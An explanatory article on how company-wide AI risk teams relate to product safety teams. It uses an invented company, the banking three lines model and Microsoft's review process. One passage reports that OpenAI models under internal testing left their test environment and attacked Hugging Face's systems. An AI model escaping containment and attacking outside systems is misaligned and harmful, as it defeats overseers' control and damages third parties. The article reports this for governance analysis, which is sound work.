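# Company-wide AI risk teams in large organisations and how they relate to product safety teams

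## What is a cross-cutting AI risk function, and why do large organisations have one?

A cross-cutting AI risk function is a team that identifies, tracks and reports AI risks across all of an organisation's business units, which are divisions with their own products, budget and head. A product safety team is responsible for the safety of one product or product line and usually works inside the unit that builds it. Many large companies that develop or use AI have both. Banks have long had a similar arrangement, in which trading desks and loan departments manage their own risks while a central office monitors the bank's total risk.

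Halvern, an invented company with four business units and twelve products, illustrates the difference. Its consumer unit runs a chat assistant, a search engine, a photo editor and a homework tutor for children. Its office unit sells email, a word processor and a tool that takes notes in meetings. A third unit sells other firms a coding assistant, a customer-service bot that banks put on their websites, and a program that ranks job applicants. The health unit has a symptom checker and a dictation tool for doctors. All twelve products run on one language model, which Halvern's research division trains. Each product has its own safety team, and a central AI risk team of fifteen people covers the whole company.

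Suppose the research division gives the units a new version of the model that provides dangerous drug doses when a user phrases the request as a scene in a play. The tutor's safety team finds three strange conversations, attributes them to a gap in its word filter and fixes the filter. The symptom checker's team notices something similar and rewrites its instructions to the model. The chat assistant's team sees forty cases among several million conversations and ranks the problem low. Each decision is reasonable for that team's product. But someone has to compare the teams' reports before anyone can tell that the fault lies in the model, and that the bank bot and the doctors' dictation tool probably have it too.

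### Shared models, launches and use inside the company

Halvern's language model is a shared model, which means a single AI model that several of a company's products run on. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives a real example, MAI-Image-2, an image generator that runs inside Bing Image Creator and that customers can also build into their own applications. A flaw in a shared model can reach every product at once, although each product's filters and instructions change how the flaw appears. Testing the model alone is not enough, however, because, as Microsoft points out, risk increasingly depends on how engineers combine models with tools, data and permissions.

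A launch review is the check that a model or product must pass before release. When products share a model, a company needs to review both the model and the products. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a forum at Google DeepMind, the group's AI laboratory, approves model releases, while other reviewers handle the many applications that Google builds on those models.

Some uses of a model never involve a launch. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that develops it. Companies often run such systems with fewer safeguards than customers get. Researchers may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and may give it write access to experimental code or permission to start training runs. Engineers can also change internal systems continuously,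 so there is no obvious date for a review. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) forecasts that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. At Halvern, the research division's use of an unreleased model isn't part of any of the twelve products, so none of the product safety teams has a reason to look at it.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches set thresholds. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology when it can give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, lists twelve companies with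 such policies, nine of which state conditions for halting a deployment. Companies revise these policies often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine numbered versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023.

The tests in such a framework concern the model, so running them rarely fits within a product team's work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses developers' safety practices, notes that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached, but that these frameworks sometimes do not make clear who has the authority to decide.

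### What such teams call themselves

Organisations seldom use the phrase "cross-cutting AI risk function". The more usual names are these:

- A responsible AI office writes the company's rules for AI and reviews sensitive uses, with an emphasis on fairness, privacy, transparency and misuse. Microsoft has one.
- An AI governance team often has a wider job than risk. In the technology and consulting firms that *Making the Right Thing* (2025) describes, it decides which AI ideas to pursue, staffs the projects and sees to legal compliance.
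- A preparedness team tests the most capable models for catastrophic risks. The name comes from OpenAI, and the team's present state is a matter of dispute: according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July 2026, while OpenAI says that it remains.
- A trust and safety team deals with abuse by users. Such teams grew up around the moderation of posts and accounts, and many now also cover what a company's own models produce, for example sexual content or advice on self-harm.
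- Model risk management is the banks' term. It covers the quantitative models on which a bank relies, including credit scores and pricing formulas far older than today's AI. It usually belongs to the second line in the three lines model, which separates those who run an activity from those who set rules and challenge them, and both from internal audit.

These titles are a poor guide to what a team covers. Google's report has a foreword by the vice president for trust and safety, but ranges from child safety to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). Many organisations have no dedicated team. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026) cites figures in which information security has primary responsibility for AI oversight in 21% of cases, data and analytics in 17%, and dedicated AI governance roles in only 14%.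 A team's remit is a better test of whether it is a cross-cutting function. A security department that keeps and reports on the only company-wide record of AI risks may well be one, while an "AI governance team" that approves projects for one division is not.

### Two traditions

These teams draw on two bodies of work. Responsible AI work, which academics mostly call AI ethics, starts from harms that AI systems already cause, such as a hiring tool that marks down women, a leak of private data, or a chatbot that helps a stalker. Frontier safety work, which is part of the field academics call AI safety, starts from what more capable models could make possible, such as help with a biological weapon or a system that its operators can no longer control. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) makes much the same distinction, placing fairness, accountability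 and immediate social impact under ethics, and robustness, alignment (making systems pursue what people intend) and existential risk under safety.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers engage little with each other's work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. On those scores, 95.4% of the papers counted as disengaged, and only 59 made a serious attempt to bridge the fields. This suggests separation more than hostility, since a paper on one narrow technical problem need not discuss a neighbouring field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the fields share concerns, including transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

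Companies can reproduce the split. In late 2023 OpenAI had a Safety Systems team for existing problems such as racist bias and a Superalignment team for imagined future systems, with Preparedness in between, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *OpenAI lays out plan for dealing with dangers of AI*. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when one group handles only fairness and another only alignment, problems that involve both get missed. Persuasion is such a problem. The same ability of the same model would worry a responsible AI specialist at Halvern because a child could come to depend on the homework tutor, and a frontier safety specialist because it could be used for political manipulation on a large scale.

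### Where the idea came from

The company-wide risk office began in finance. *Organizational responses to risk* (2009), a chapter on the rise of the chief risk officer, traces the title to 1993, when James Lam took it at GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric. The role borrowed from that of the chief information officer and oversaw many kinds of risk management and internal assurance, whereas earlier practice had centred on buying insurance. Lam (2016) recalls in *Next Frontier* that companies built their first such programmes in the early 1990s to deal with financial concerns such as aggregate market and credit risk. Ten trading desks can each stay within their limits while all holding the same bet, and no desk head can see the aggregate risk. Lam later became the first chief risk officer at the investment firm Fidelity, where he oversaw risk across 40 businesses, according to *James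 Lam*, a Stanford Law School speaker profile.

Banks then extended the approach to their models. The consultancy Bain traces formal model risk management to guidance on model validation from a US bank regulator in 2000 and to joint guidance from several agencies in 2011. Both pushed banks to document their models and have them validated and challenged.

Technology companies came to the subject later, and began publishing AI principles and setting up ethics offices from about 2017. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, dates most of these companies' active engagement from 2018. Microsoft wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook for its AI work, in 2019. In the earlier studies in the review, the work was done mostly by individual advocates, who improvised, and some developers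 found bias in their systems by chance. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialised jobs and regular procedures, though staff still often lack training and support from their organisations. Because 106 of the 161 studies used interviews, the evidence for this trend relies heavily on practitioners' accounts of their own work.

Teams for catastrophic risk followed in 2023. In July, leading developers made voluntary safety commitments, and in September the first frontier safety framework appeared. In October, OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in *Frontier risk and preparedness*, as part of its contribution to the UK's AI Safety Summit. The team was to track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks in four areas: individualised persuasion; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI systems that copy and adapt themselves without human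 help.

### Why companies create one

Companies tend to cite consistency as the reason for having a cross-cutting AI risk function. Without a common rule, Halvern's twelve product teams would each define an unacceptable answer differently, and a customer who uses three of the products would encounter three definitions. For consistency, Microsoft applies one standard to all its models, platforms and applications. However, a common standard does not guarantee that teams will follow it. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) draws on assessments across several semi-independent business units, where group-wide principles served mainly as a reference and central teams often offered templates and training without requiring anyone to use them.

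Gaps between units are a stronger reason, because no product team can close them by doing its own job better. The fault in Halvern's model and the research division's use of an unreleased system are both examples. Other gaps arise when every department leaves a risk to someone else, so that nobody is responsible for it. In interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), some professionals said that departments did not want responsibility for AI compliance, especially for keeping the documentation, and thought that another department should handle it. Marketing and business development staff tended to hold outside suppliers or the compliance department accountable.

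Regulation is another reason to have a company-wide team, since many of the newer duties fall on the company as a whole. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires a large frontier developer to write, follow and publish a framework for catastrophic risk, which a team responsible for one product could not write. A company-wide team also avoids repeating legal work for each product. While rewriting its standard, Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws, a task that few product teams could take on alone.

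Large organisations also have a central AI risk function to protect their reputation, since customers and newspapers blame the company, whichever unit made the mistake. Deng and colleagues cite early research in which organisations told practitioners to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of actively looking for harmful bias. In a brief from about 2023, Bain reported that nearly a quarter of the Fortune 20, the twenty largest US companies by revenue, already had a single organisation-wide leader for responsible AI. It also stated that companies with a comprehensive approach earn twice as much profit from their AI efforts. That figure deserves caution because Bain sells advice on the subject and bases the claim on its own experience. Companies that run their AI projects well may also be the ones that organise their risk work well.

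## How does its work differ from that of a product safety team?

At Halvern, the homework tutor's safety team spends its week reading flagged conversations, adjusting filters and testing the next release with the kinds of questions children type. The central AI risk team of fifteen could not do this for twelve products. Instead, it compares what the product teams report, tests the model they all use, and follows uses of AI that no product team covers.

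| | Product safety team | Cross-cutting AI risk function |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One product, its users and its safeguards | All products, shared models and internal uses, and the links between them |
| Time horizon | This week's incidents and the next release | Several generations of models, and coming laws |
| Information | Detailed and immediate: conversations, complaints, filter logs | Broad but often second-hand: reports from the units, plus its own tests |
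| Incentives | Shares its unit's interest in launching the product | Gains little from a launch, so may ask for too much caution |
| Skills | Knowledge of the product's engineering and users | Risk assessment, law, model testing, comparison across products |
| Measures of success | Fewer harmful answers, faster fixes | Fewer gaps in coverage, faster spread of a fix from one product to the rest |

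The incentives differ because the tutor team belongs to the consumer unit, whose results depend on the tutor's growth. *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) describes the same conflict in banks, where management used to base pay more on financial results than on how well staff controlled risk. The paper suggests keeping bonuses small and paying them only to staff who have met a control objective. Halvern could apply this by withholding the tutor managers' launch bonuses until the safety tests are complete.

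Success is harder to measure for the central team. The tutor's team can count harmful answers per thousand conversations before and after a fix. The central team can count the risks it has identified, but that number rises both when the company becomes more dangerous and when the team gets better at finding them. A year with few reported incidents may mean that the team has done good work or that the units have stopped reporting.

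### The three lines model

Banks usually describe this division of work with the three lines model. Halvern's symptom checker can serve to explain it.

The first line is the people who build, sell and run the product. They are responsible for its risks because their daily decisions create those risks. For the symptom checker, this includes the engineers, the product manager and the product safety team, who test its answers, set its filters and watch for failures. Arndorfer and Minto explain that controls at this level can be detailed, down to the single transaction, because the staff know the workflow and can spot its weaknesses early.

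The second line consists of specialists in risk and compliance, including Halvern's central AI risk team. They write rules that the business must build into its procedures, help staff follow them, and check and challenge the results. The central team might require every product that gives medical information to pass a test on drug doses. It could supply the questions and investigate if the symptom checker's score looked suspiciously high.

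The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of both groups and reports to the board of directors. Auditors assess the organisation's risks at least once a year, rather than watching products from day to day, and concentrate on the units where the most risk remains after controls. At Halvern, an auditor might look for evidence that the central team had challenged any product's test results in the past year. Auditors must be independent of management, which includes both business and risk staff. Arndorfer and Minto would add a fourth line for banks and insurers, made up of external auditors and government supervisors.

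The model's origins are obscure. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, suggested something similar in 1999, and the idea spread quickly after the 2007–09 financial crisis. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, published the best-known version in 2013 and revised it in 2020. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

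Product safety teams do not fit the scheme neatly. *The three lines of defence*, an editorial on the financial news site Risk.net, notes that bond traders and auditors are easy to place, but risk specialists who sit with individual business lines are harder. Some banks have responded by splitting the first line into 1a and 1b, where 1b usually means control staff inside the business. In *Operational risk and the three lines of defence in UK financial institutions*, Mabwe, Ring and Webb found such splits and no common understanding of the model. They concluded that this confusion was leading to duplicated roles and gaps in coverage. FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), a guide from a standards body for wholesale financial markets, also warns that split lines can dilute or fragment responsibility.

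Halvern's product safety teams resemble a bank's 1b staff. They are specialists in safety, but the head of their unit sets their priorities. The company therefore cannot treat their approval as an independent check, however conscientious they are.

### Applying the model to AI companies

As of 2023, the large technology companies did not mention the three lines model in their public filings, although they had internal audit departments. Under this model, the first line would run from the managers of individual AI products, or the lead researchers of individual projects in a smaller laboratory, up to the executive in charge of product development or research. A single executive should hold final responsibility, because two who share it can each leave a problem to the other. These managers and researchers would look for risks using incident databases and imagined scenarios, estimate the risks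 by testing the AI model, and reduce them, for instance by training the AI model further or restricting access to it.

The second line would consist mainly of the risk management team and the legal and compliance team, and a chief risk officer would be responsible for the whole process. Large technology companies already have risk management teams, but these have dealt mostly with risks to the business, such as lawsuits, and much less with harm to society. Most smaller laboratories had no such team in 2023, though OpenAI's new Preparedness team was an exception. A lawyer who only writes opinions supports the business from the second line, while one who must ensure that a product complies with the law is part of the first.

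Technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and companies should arguably avoid giving them that role, even though they might seem to belong in the second line. But a company-wide risk team often grows out of a responsible AI office or a safety research group, which would then have to accept that its job includes monitoring colleagues as well as advising them.

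For the third line, a large company could add AI specialists to its audit department. A laboratory without an audit department would have to give the task to at least one person.

Supporters expect this arrangement to reduce harm partly because a company that assigns every risk to someone discovers the risks that two teams had each believed the other was handling. Auditors may also find that a practice which looks sound on paper does not work, for example because testers rely on a single list of known dangers. They also give the board a source of information other than the executives it oversees. The argument about ineffective practices is the most persuasive for AI laboratories, because in 2023 they often ran extensive tests before releasing a model but apparently had nobody mainly responsible for checking, independently of management, whether those tests worked.

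These arguments are theoretical. No good study has established that the model reduces risk in any industry, and Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, call its effectiveness untested. Public databases contain many AI incidents, some of them severe, but do not show how many arose from gaps between teams. Even good evidence from banks might not apply to AI companies, which do more research and whose AI models have a much wider range of uses. The results would also depend heavily on how a company applied the model and whether its staff were able and willing to find faults.

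### Criticism from banking

The harshest judgement of the three lines comes from *Changing banking for good* (2013), the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' report on its inquiry after the financial crisis and the rigging of the Libor interest rate. Many banks had adopted the system with regulators' encouragement. The commission thought that it had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security", blurred responsibilities and diluted accountability. Risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge front-line staff effectively, and much of the work became box-ticking.

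Two cases in Arndorfer and Minto illustrate the criticism. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, held unauthorised positions for more than a year. The bank's back office and risk control departments noticed irregularities and launched several inquiries, but Kerviel gave false answers that nobody challenged forcefully enough. Arndorfer and Minto treat this as a problem of expertise, since control staff tend to be less senior than traders and earn less. At the Swiss bank UBS, information about a growing exposure to US mortgages was so watered down in general reports that top management did not see its true size. The bank's auditors found weaknesses at the trading desk concerned but took months to complete their report.

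Halvern's central team could fail as Société Générale's control staff did. If the symptom checker's engineers say a strange result is an error in the test, a risk specialist who cannot read the code has little choice but to accept this. A specialist who can read the code may have worked beside the engineers for years and come to share their view. Arndorfer and Minto also warn of this. The Risk.net editorial warns of the opposite danger, that risk managers become so distant that they stop helping the business solve its problems.

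Another criticism is that a strong central team encourages product staff to leave risk to others. An adviser quoted by StrategicRisk said that the first line (product staff) may defer to the second (the central team) if the second is too "heavy", while coordination can weaken if it is too "light". For example, if Halvern's central team tested the shared model for harmful advice about self-injury, the tutor's team might drop its own tests, even though the central team never tried the model with the tutor's memory of a child's earlier lessons.

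Soin, Varoutsa and Taylor give a more mixed picture in *Blurred lines*, for which they interviewed 19 financial services professionals, nine from the first line and ten from the second. Some said that front-line staff did not really think of themselves as a first line and just got on with their work. Interviewees also described conflicts in which the front line had power because it brought in the revenue. But in many cases firms considered the views of risk managers equally important, and ignoring them had consequences. Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common either situation is. The scandals at Société Générale and UBS also don't show whether the model was at fault, because nobody knows how either bank would have fared without it.

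### When the people who test a model also build it

The three lines model works best when a company can easily distinguish the people who take a risk from the people who check it, which is often difficult in AI development. Testing a model for dangerous abilities requires many of the skills needed to train one, since a tester must know how to get the model to perform at its best. Testers also need early access, because a fault may be easier to correct during training than after release. Halvern's research division will therefore probably test its own model, and some of the researchers may be testing safeguards they designed.

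According to Constantin, OpenAI's Preparedness team both assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Under the three lines model, the first line designs safeguards and the second independently judges whether they are good enough, but a team that does both has to judge its own work.

The dispute over that team's present state also raises the problem of how to combine expert judgements on separate subjects. Constantin wrote that OpenAI had given biological and cyber risks to different senior staff in existing teams, leaving no single team with a view of all the risks. OpenAI replied that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. By OpenAI's account, one person can still bring the subjects together. But this amounts to a company-wide assessment only if someone under the head of safety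 has the time and the duty to make one, for instance when a model falls slightly short of the threshold in several areas at once.

Banks may be moving in the same direction with AI. A conference summary on Risk.net's *Three lines of defence* page reports that banks' model managers want a say in development and expect the first line to take charge of testing AI models. Taking part early should make their criticism better informed, but it also makes them partly responsible for the design they will later have to judge.

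A company without independent testers can still give some decisions about testing to another team. Halvern's researchers could run the tests while the central team sets the pass mark in advance, sees the raw results and repeats a sample of the tests. The researchers would still have an interest in the outcome, but they would find it harder to explain away a bad result.

### What only a company-wide view catches

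The IIA's *Evolution reassessing our lines of defence* observes that controls often break down at the boundaries between functions, particularly when processes are complex or changing. Both conditions are common in companies that build AI into many products at once.

Suppose Halvern's program for ranking job applicants slightly prefers text written by the model it runs on. Applicants who draft their letters with Halvern's word processor, which uses the same model, would gain an unfair advantage. The word processor's team would see satisfied customers, and the ranking team would see plausible scores. Because the products belong to different business units, neither team would have much reason to test them together.

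Incidents can also form a pattern that no single team would notice. If each of the twelve product teams receives two complaints a month about the model inventing a telephone number, each may reasonably rank the problem low. Across the company that is 24 complaints a month, which would be enough to justify checking whether fraudsters have begun to register the invented numbers. The central team can only spot the pattern if the product teams record the complaints and describe them in similar terms.

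Internal deployment, which no product team covers, has already led to a serious incident. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, models under routine internal testing left their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main one was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. After the incident, OpenAI planned to centralise its incident response, among other changes. But a central team will also overlook the research division if its remit covers only products and launches.

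Companies disagree about how much of this work needs a company-wide view. *Banks split over AI risk management* describes one camp that treats AI as a model risk for specialised teams and another that treats it as an enterprise risk for senior leaders to oversee. Specialists who validate one model at a time can be very thorough and still miss the link between the word processor and the ranking program. Senior leaders have the authority to look across units, but they would need technical staff to find the link.

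### Twelve products and one model

A shared model changes the company's risk even when it leaves each product's risk unchanged. Suppose each of Halvern's twelve products has a 2% chance of a severe failure in any year.

If the failures are independent, the number of products that fail in a year follows a binomial distribution. The probability that none fails is 0.98^12, or about 78.5%. The probability of exactly one failure is about 19.2%, and of exactly two, about 2.2%. This leaves about 0.15% for three or more failures, or roughly one year in 650.

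If every failure comes from the shared model, either all twelve products fail or none does. The probability that all twelve fail in a given year is 2%. A year with at least three failures is thirteen times as likely as it would be if the products failed independently.

Real products would fall between these extremes. The middle row of the table shows the case where the shared model and the product's own faults contribute equally to each product's 2% risk.

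| Where failures come from | A given product fails | At least one fails | Three or more fail | All twelve fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each product's own faults | 2% | 21.5% | 0.15% | Practically 0% |
| Half own faults, half shared model | 2% | 12.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| The shared model only | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Each product team sees a 2% risk in every row. The tutor's team could measure its own risk perfectly and still not know which row describes Halvern, because the rows differ only in how often products fail together. The average number of failures is 0.24 a year in every row, so a company that relied on it would miss the difference. A company that counted years without a failure would wrongly conclude that it was safer with a shared cause. With a shared cause, 98% of years pass without a severe failure, compared with 78.5% when the causes are independent, but every product fails in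 the remaining 2%.

The central team could test how closely the products are linked by giving the same harmful request to all twelve and recording which of them fail together. It could also compare near misses. It could not rely on severe failures for this, since it might wait decades for them. The tests would probably put Halvern somewhere in the middle of the table, because some products' filters will stop a fault that others let through.

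### What the product team knows

Whether a fault in the model harms anyone depends on details that the central team rarely has. In the case of the drug doses and the scenes from plays, the central team could have listed the symptom checker and the doctors' dictation tool as two medical products with the same fault. The dictation tool's team would know that doctors read each note before signing it and would notice a dose they never mentioned. The symptom checker's team would know that many people use it alone at night and act on the answer at once. The tutor's team would know that children have homework about plays, so a filter that blocked every dramatic scene would make the product useless for English lessons.

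Much of this knowledge never reaches a report. Soin and colleagues found that the knowledge gap between the first and second lines helped make it hard to keep risk management independent. In *The practice of Risk Oversight since the Global Financial Crisis*, Zhivitskaya (2015) drew on interviews and 17 weeks of fieldwork in major London financial institutions, and found a continuous struggle to give the people who oversee risk accurate and comprehensive information. Overseers may not realise how much is missing, because they see what the business chooses to show them. If Halvern's central team relied on its own list and ordered the same filter for all twelve products, the filter could spoil the tutor and slow the doctors down while leaving the symptom checker's users no safer.

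## What does such a team do from day to day?

A company-wide AI risk team follows an AI system from the first proposal until long after release. Suppose Halvern's office unit wants its note-taking tool to email people the tasks they agreed to in a meeting, and then to tell their managers who has finished them. The product team knows how the feature works and who will use it. The central team decides how closely to examine the feature, compares it with other products, and keeps records for later review. Microsoft's yearly report on how it does this work is a useful real example, although the company is describing itself.

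### Who does the work at Microsoft

Microsoft's central team is the Office of Responsible AI. According to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, the office sets company-wide policy, defines governance structures, gives teams resources for adopting the policy, reviews sensitive uses, and helps shape public policy on AI. Its main rulebook is the Responsible AI Standard.

The office relies on people in the divisions to put the Standard into practice. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes their roles. In each group, a corporate vice president is accountable for following the rules, and a division lead runs the process and keeps the vice president informed. Champions, who belong to a network that Microsoft started in 2020, help product teams apply the Standard and prepare for reviews. They resemble embedded staff, who are risk specialists that work inside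 a product team but keep a tie to the central team. Engineers can ask them about a problem while the design is still easy to change.

The vice presidents also sit on the Responsible AI Council, which meets every quarter. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council together. Researchers on the Aether (AI Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) committee keep the programme informed about new issues, while the Office of Responsible AI reviews the sensitive cases.

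### The inventory and the first sort

A new system first needs an entry in the inventory, the company's list of AI systems. For the note-taking feature, Halvern's product team would record its purpose, the version of the shared model it runs on, the data it reads and the actions it can take without human approval. The central team would define these fields so that entries from twelve products can be compared. It would also look for systems that nobody has entered, such as the research division's internal tools.

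An inventory of AI systems is most useful when something changes, such as the law, because the company can use it to work out whom to ask. Before an EU ban on certain AI practices, including social scoring, took effect in February 2025, Microsoft sent its engineering teams questions to find out whether any existing system might fall under the ban. Experts read the answers and followed up on unclear ones. The questions stayed in the company's workflow tool, so teams building new systems answer them too.

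In the past year, Microsoft rewrote the Standard and for the first time added a chapter on deploying other companies' AI applications. Teams must enter these applications in an internal registry too, with their intended uses, operating context and known limitations.

The central team then needs a way to sort systems into risk tiers, which are levels that determine how much review each one gets. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft lists restricted, sensitive and unsupported uses. The Office of Responsible AI defines the restricted ones and updates them periodically. A use is sensitive if its foreseeable use or misuse meets at least one of three criteria:

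- It could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, for example by deciding who gets healthcare first.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury.
- It could restrict or undermine someone's human rights.

Halvern's note-taking feature would probably meet the first criterion, because managers could use its reports when deciding on pay or dismissals. The product team might not notice this if it thinks of the feature as a reminder service. The central team helps by asking about likely uses as well as intended ones.

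Assigning a tier also requires judging how bad a harm would be. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) recommends three measures from the United Nations' guidance on business and human rights: how many people a harm affects, how serious it is, and how far the company can put it right. The number of people alone would be a poor guide. A fault in Halvern's photo editor might spoil a million pictures that users can edit again, while a fault in the program that ranks job applicants might affect only a few hundred people, who would miss out on a job without ever learning why.

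### When more proposals arrive than the team can review

Suppose Halvern's product teams send the central team thirty proposals a week, and it can review twenty. The queue grows by ten a week and reaches 130 after 13 weeks. A new proposal then waits six and a half weeks, even if it is a minor change to the photo editor. Product teams with a launch date to meet may start describing their changes as too small to need a review.

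The central team could instead write rules that let product teams settle the simpler cases themselves. If the rules cover 40% of proposals, twelve a week stay with the product teams and eighteen go to the central team. The queue then shrinks by only two a week, so the 130 waiting proposals would take 65 weeks to clear. If the rules also apply to the queue and cover 40% of it, 52 proposals go back to the product teams at once and the other 78 take 39 weeks to clear.

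Microsoft has had a similar increase. It reported that its teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for expert guidance in 2024, or about 25 a week. Between July 2025 and June 2026 they submitted nearly 2,500, or about 48 a week. Employees now answer a small set of factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements that apply. An engineer can reliably say whether a feature sends email without approval, but would need a specialist's judgement to say whether it is "high risk".

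The drawback of this arrangement is that the central team no longer sees cases that were sorted wrongly. The note-taking team might answer "no" when asked whether its feature evaluates employees, since the feature only lists finished tasks. The rules would then leave the case with the product team, and in the central team's records it would look like any case that belonged there. Such mistakes are unlikely to be random, because an ambiguous question can mislead every team that reads it, and a team in a hurry has a reason to prefer the answer that avoids a review.

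Spot checks can address this. The central team draws a random sample of the cases that product teams have settled and answers the sorting questions again, using the design documents. Over 13 weeks, Halvern's product teams would settle 156 cases. If the central team spent its two spare reviews a week on spot checks, it would examine 26 of them. Suppose eight of the 156 should have gone to the central team. There is about a 22% chance that the sample would include none of the eight, so finding no such cases would be weak evidence that the rules work. The team would also have no time left for the old queue.

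However, a spot check should take less time than a full review because the team is only checking the sorting. If four checks take as long as one review, the team could use one of its two spare reviews each week to check four cases and the other to reduce the queue. Over 13 weeks it would check 52 cases, and the chance of missing all eight errors would fall to about 4%. The queue would take twice as long to clear, which may justify hiring temporary reviewers.

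The central team could add targeted checks on products for children or patients. It would still need the random sample, since cases chosen because they are risky don't show how often the rules fail overall. When a check finds an error, the team should recall that case, look for others where a product team gave the same answer, and reword the question if several teams misread it. Microsoft introduced quality control along with its automatic sorting, but does not give an error rate.

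### Impact assessments and company-wide rules

When a system needs closer examination, the product team writes an impact assessment that sets out whom the system could affect, how it could harm them and what the team will do about it. Microsoft described the assessment as the "main driving force" in its Standard before the recent rewrite. The team developing a system had to document the outcome for each requirement under 14 goals, which ranged from fairness to security.

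Copilot Health, a part of Microsoft's assistant where users can share medical records and data from wearable devices, shows how a product team and a company-wide risk team share the work. Microsoft reports that the product team worked with the Office of Responsible AI to identify risks, including that answers might not rest on credible medical sources and that the assistant might answer without knowing enough about the user. For instance, someone who asks about a sore calf may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which makes a blood clot more likely. The product team then designed the assistant to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians, along with members of the public, evaluated the product before a limited release in May 2026.

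At Halvern, the note-taking team would know that its tool sometimes assigns a task to the wrong speaker. The central team might know from the job-ranking program that managers trust automated lists too much. Together, these problems could lead to an employee getting a bad review for neglecting someone else's task, which is a more serious risk than either problem suggests alone.

An assessment also goes out of date. Allison-Hope and colleagues recommend that companies assess risk continuously instead of once. Halvern could require a team to reopen its assessment whenever the shared model changes, the product gains access to new data, or a new group of people starts using it.

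The central team uses company-wide requirements to spread what it learns from individual cases. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite Microsoft's Standard, which now has core and scenario requirements. Core requirements always apply to a given type of technology, whether a model, a platform for developers or a finished application. Scenario requirements cover particular situations, such as AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) gives the example of systems with the most significant cyber capabilities, to which the company applies some of its strictest measures.

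This structure lets the central team change a scenario rule without rewriting everything else. One new set of scenario requirements covers assistants that hold open-ended conversations and remember users. Their developers must use techniques to prevent the assistant from behaving as if it were human, and must add stronger safeguards for young people. The Office of Responsible AI issues early guidance for technologies too new for a settled rule. Product teams tell the policy writers which rules are technically feasible, because a rule that engineers cannot carry out will only produce requests for exceptions.

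### Testing by a shared team

Product teams can run routine tests on their own systems. A shared testing team is useful for tests that need rare skills and for comparing products by the same method. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, operates independently of the product teams. It carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. Nearly 2,500 generative AI cases came up for review in a year, so most releases must depend on other tests, including those the product teams run and the measurements that Microsoft manages centrally.

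The shared team can also find out which part of a system stops a harmful answer. For the voice version of Microsoft's Copilot, internal and external testers examined both the underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the finished application, with and without its extra safeguards. One danger was that the assistant might imitate a real person's voice. The product team added a mechanism that blocks speech that differs too much from Copilot's own voices.

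Some safeguards have to be added to each product separately. When Microsoft tested its Phi-4 multimodal model, the model inferred sensitive attributes, such as personality or region of origin, from people's voices in 27% of test prompts. An instruction not to do so cut the rate to 0.4%. Any product that used the model without this instruction would presumably still have the problem. If Halvern found such a flaw, its central team would have to check that every affected product included the instruction, and each product team would have to confirm that it still worked alongside the product's other instructions.

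If the central team supplies a bad test, all twelve products may pass it for the same wrong reason, whereas a bad test used by a single product team gives only one product a misleading score. Researchers at Microsoft found significant weaknesses in common measures for attack testing and in using one AI system to grade another. The central team should therefore have people check a sample of the automated grades, and let product teams keep tests of their own.

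### Sensitive cases and exceptions

Escalation means passing a disputed or serious case to a more senior person or committee. At Microsoft, sensitive uses go to a team of specialists with backgrounds in fields including engineering, law, social science and user research. A panel of other experts from across the company can advise on difficult cases. The review produces requirements that often go beyond the Standard.

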